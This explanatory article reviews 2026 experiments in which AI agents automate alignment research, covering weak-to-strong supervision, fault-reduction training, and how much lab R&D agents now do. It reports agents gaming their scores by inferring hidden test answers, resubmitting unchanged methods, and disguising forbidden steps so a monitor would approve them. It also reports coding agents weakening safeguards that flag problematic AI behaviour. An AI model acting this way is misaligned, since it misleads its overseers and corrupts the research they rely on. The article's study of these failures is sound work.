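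*Performance gap recovered* (PGR) measures how close a method comes to this aim. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels. If the strong model reaches 65% after training on the teacher's labels, the method has recovered 5 of the 20 points, for a PGR of 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the strong model only matches the teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

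Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), used a teacher with 0.5 billion weights and a student with 4 billion. The models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. Each agent proposed its own ideas, wrote code and ran experiments, and the agents shared results on a forum. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

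The comparison favors the agents. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time. They also tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones. The agents could see their score on the test data after each of an unlimited number of submissions, so some of the 0.97 may come from fitting that test.

These differences probably don't explain the whole gap, because several quite different methods scored above 0.6. One of them, with a PGR of 0.68, is very simple. It first trains the student on the half of the examples the teacher is most confident about, then trains it more gently on all of them.

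The cost was also reasonable. At $150 an hour, the rate paid to human researchers in Anthropic's second study, 112 hours of work would cost $16,800, close to the agents' bill. Neither figure includes building the test, which took Wen and colleagues substantial effort. They report that understanding and checking the agents' methods took far less time than inventing such methods would have. This supports Leike's claim that evaluating research is easier than producing it, although here scores had already shown which methods were worth reading. Wen and colleagues expect agents rewarded only for results to eventually produce methods that are hard to understand.

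People still contributed by giving each agent a different broad direction to start from. Without this, the agents soon settled on the same few approaches, progressed more slowly and ended with a lower score. More detailed guidance did not help. In earlier trials, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents that chose their own, because the sequence led them to run full experiments before testing their ideas with small ones.

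### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

In August, Chen and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the more practical job of reducing known faults in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. The ten faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), power seeking, reward hacking and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

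Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, starting from a survey of earlier research that other agents had prepared. Each method was a program that trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The rules banned agents from using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers.

The evaluator scored each method on three to five benchmarks for the fault. For each benchmark, it calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then combined these fractions with a geometric mean. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and a tenth on a third, the ordinary average is 0.37, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.29. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall, however well it does on the others. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly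 made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents improved the score for all ten faults but did not eliminate them. For example, in tests that removed one part of the system at a time, the complete system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap on sycophancy.

For comparison, 28 researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. They had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had already written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the team then implemented it and ran the training three times. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass that idea.

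However, the agents could see how their ideas had done and try again many times, while the people could not. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. Few researchers would expect their first attempt at a training method to work without adjustment.

The agents' result is also the best of about 150 methods, so luck inflates it. If 150 methods were equally good and random variation typically moved a score by 2 points, the best one would appear about 5 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They see the result as support for a division of labour rather than as a direct contest. In this division, people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

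The main argument for that arrangement is its low cost. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 per fault. One researcher paid $150 an hour would cost $1,200 for an eight-hour day, although the agents' total excludes the cost of GPUs.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas make good starting points. They ran the agents 30 times with a researcher's starting idea and 30 times without one, and the results were similar. Giving five agents different human ideas didn't help either, even though different starting directions had helped in April. The August agents used a newer model and had a survey of the literature, and either change could explain the difference.

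Agents may therefore need little help choosing a method once somebody has chosen the benchmarks. Most of their methods were variations on published ones. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a well-known 2023 paper. This kind of research mostly requires trying many versions of a good idea, which agents can do with few resources.

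### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In both experiments, the agents were far more capable than the models they trained. Bootstrapping requires agents to align models more capable than themselves, so Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not change the training method. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours and scored each one with Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool.

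The best set, with about 2,400 examples, raised the model's score to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Published alignment training for open models has used hundreds of thousands of examples or more, so 65% is an impressive result for so little data.

It is also the closest any of these studies came to testing one handover in the bootstrapping chain, but the handover was easy. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 scored almost the same on a general index of AI capability (156 and 158), and the early version had already received some training on alignment data. Sonnet 5 also optimised directly for Petri's score on ten faults, and the final comparison used the same kind of score. Anthropic's own training has to deal with many other faults, so a method that nearly matches full training on these ten might be much worse on the rest.

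### Transfer to new data and larger models

The April methods had mixed success on new problems. Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had found on the chat data and used them to judge whether mathematical answers and computer programs were correct. They allowed changes to the settings but not the methods. The best method worked on both. The second worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the student's guesses before any training, which were much worse for code.

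Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and corrects the labels before training. It had a PGR of 0.78 on the original chat data, but in production it improved the result by only half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The method depends on the model clearly preferring one of two answers before training, and its preferences were too weak on the production data. They suspect that they asked the model in the wrong way and that a better way might have worked. Someone would still have to find that better way, which is part of the work of using the agents' research.

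The August methods transferred better. For each fault, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark secret from the agents, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on that benchmark for all ten faults. The methods they selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced almost all of the faults in Petri's simulated conversations. The Petri result is particularly useful because nobody had used Petri to choose among these methods, so picking the luckiest score can't explain it.

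When agents worked to raise the score on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others, so having several benchmarks per fault seems to have mattered. Critics would expect this lack of transfer if agents learn to satisfy a test without fixing the underlying fault, but it also suggests that testing against several benchmarks could help.

A 4.7-fold increase in model size is still modest. VeLO, the learned optimiser, had problems on models more than 20 times larger than most of those it was trained on. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements persist through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could undo them.

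### How the agents gamed their scores

In April, agents found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Some exploited patterns in the data that revealed the right labels. For example, the most common answer to a mathematics problem is often correct. Some repeated the same training with different random starting points and kept the best result. Others used their scores to work out some of the hidden test answers. On the coding problems, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they didn't need the weak teacher.

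None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Testing on new data did not always expose the problem, because some of the patterns also appeared in the new mathematics and coding data. Wen and colleagues therefore ran their main experiment on the chat data, which was harder to exploit, and recommend testing every method on entirely new datasets.

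In the August study, Chen and colleagues kept all test examples away from the agents and had a monitoring model read each program before it ran. Afterwards, another monitor read the full records of the agents' work, including their reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In the rest, agents mostly built training data to imitate a benchmark or disguised a forbidden step so the monitor would approve it. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and none became a reported result.

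A rate of 2.4% is low enough for useful research if the monitor catches nearly all the cheating. But the monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may miss whatever they don't recognise as cheating. Chen and colleagues also point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that was trying hard could do more damage, for example by tampering with the scoring.

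Problems of this kind have also occurred in ordinary work. OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). An alignment researcher would need access to such safeguards to study and improve them.

### Which parts of research agents take over first

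People chose the problem and the measure of success before the Anthropic experiments began. OpenAI's figures, published in November 2026, cover a wider range of work because they come from tasks its researchers gave to agents in their daily jobs. Most of these tasks are general AI research, but the same skills are useful for alignment experiments. EconoTimes reports that the share of tasks agents completed without human help rose quickly between March and October.

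| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. If agents always completed 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, increasing the share of easy tasks from 26% to 72% would raise overall success from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. Newer models are more capable than those from March, so a change in tasks is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

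Success also depended on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for running finished models. People can test that code, so a task can evidently be easy to check and still be hard for an agent.

The agents do very little of the planning. In September, OpenAI sorted its agents' output tokens by type of research work and found that high-level planning was "a minimal fraction" of the total. Counting tokens understates planning, because a decision that directs months of work may fit on one page while the resulting code runs to thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

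Researchers interviewed for OpenAI's November report complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

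Anthropic's figures show a similar shift. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI, where "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. None of the work counted as fully autonomous, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude supplied the ratings, so the index may contain errors that a human rater would not make.

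### Faster research still needs computing power

Research doesn't speed up in proportion to the work that agents take on, because somebody still has to run the experiments. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (range 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

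Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than half of the increase once the growth in computing power for research is taken into account. The argument uses a model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

In this model, ten times as much research labour with the same computing power speeds up progress only about 3.5 times (10^0.55 ≈ 3.5). A tenfold speedup also requires ten times as much computing power for experiments. Leike's remark that "all you need to do is buy more GPUs" therefore holds only if those GPUs run the experiments as well as the agents. The need for extra computing power may be less of a problem for alignment, because safety research often needs much less of it than training a leading model does, as Anthropic notes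 in material summarised by IT之家. The August experiments, for instance, needed only half an hour on one GPU per method.

### Agents that can't yet design the tests

In both Anthropic studies, people decide what to measure. Wen and colleagues expect this to become the main bottleneck in alignment research as agents take over proposing and testing ideas. Agents would remove that bottleneck if they could design good evaluations themselves.

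METR tested AI models in November 2026 and updated its estimates of how long a task they can complete, measured by the time a person would need (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). It found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of the new tests, which depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

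These are close to the abilities that the plan for automated alignment research depends on most. Judging philosophical arguments is a form of conceptual research, and researchers need a new evaluation whenever a model develops a fault that nobody has measured before. The results fit the critics' prediction that agents will be least reliable at this kind of work. They also weaken the argument that skill on checkable tasks automatically brings good judgement, since the models that failed these tests come from a generation that is very good at programming.

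But METR could tell that the evaluations were poor, and Bowkis and colleagues worry most about errors that nobody notices. That danger may increase as models improve, if their evaluations start to convince experts before they become reliable.

### What nobody has measured

In these studies, agents reduced faults that already had benchmarks. Chen and colleagues say that without a benchmark for a new or rare fault, their agents have nothing to improve against. They list eliciting a model's latent knowledge among the problems their method does not cover. No one in these studies asked agents for an overall safety assessment, or tested whether people who relied on the agents' research would correctly estimate the chance that a new model was scheming.

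Weak-to-strong supervision could eventually help with such problems. Wen and colleagues argue that a general solution would let people train agents for tasks that have no clear score. But so far they have tested the agents' methods only on tasks where they already knew the right answers. The second method failed on code, and someone who used it on a hard-to-check task might not notice a similar failure.

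The experiments also don't show how errors in one piece of AI research affect others, but mathematics provides an example. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of AI-written mathematical results. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a wrong sign in one argument, on which other work depended, and revised 14 more. Mathematicians have exact rules for finding such a mistake, and this one was found within a day. A false assumption about how models behave could likewise spread through a set of safety studies, but it could take much longer to find.

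The experiments were also very short. An agent with 48 hours can fit in up to 96 half-hour training runs but only four half-day ones. Chen and colleagues expect some serious faults to appear only when a model works on its own for days, so testing each attempted fix would take at least that long. They worry that alignment research will then improve more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.
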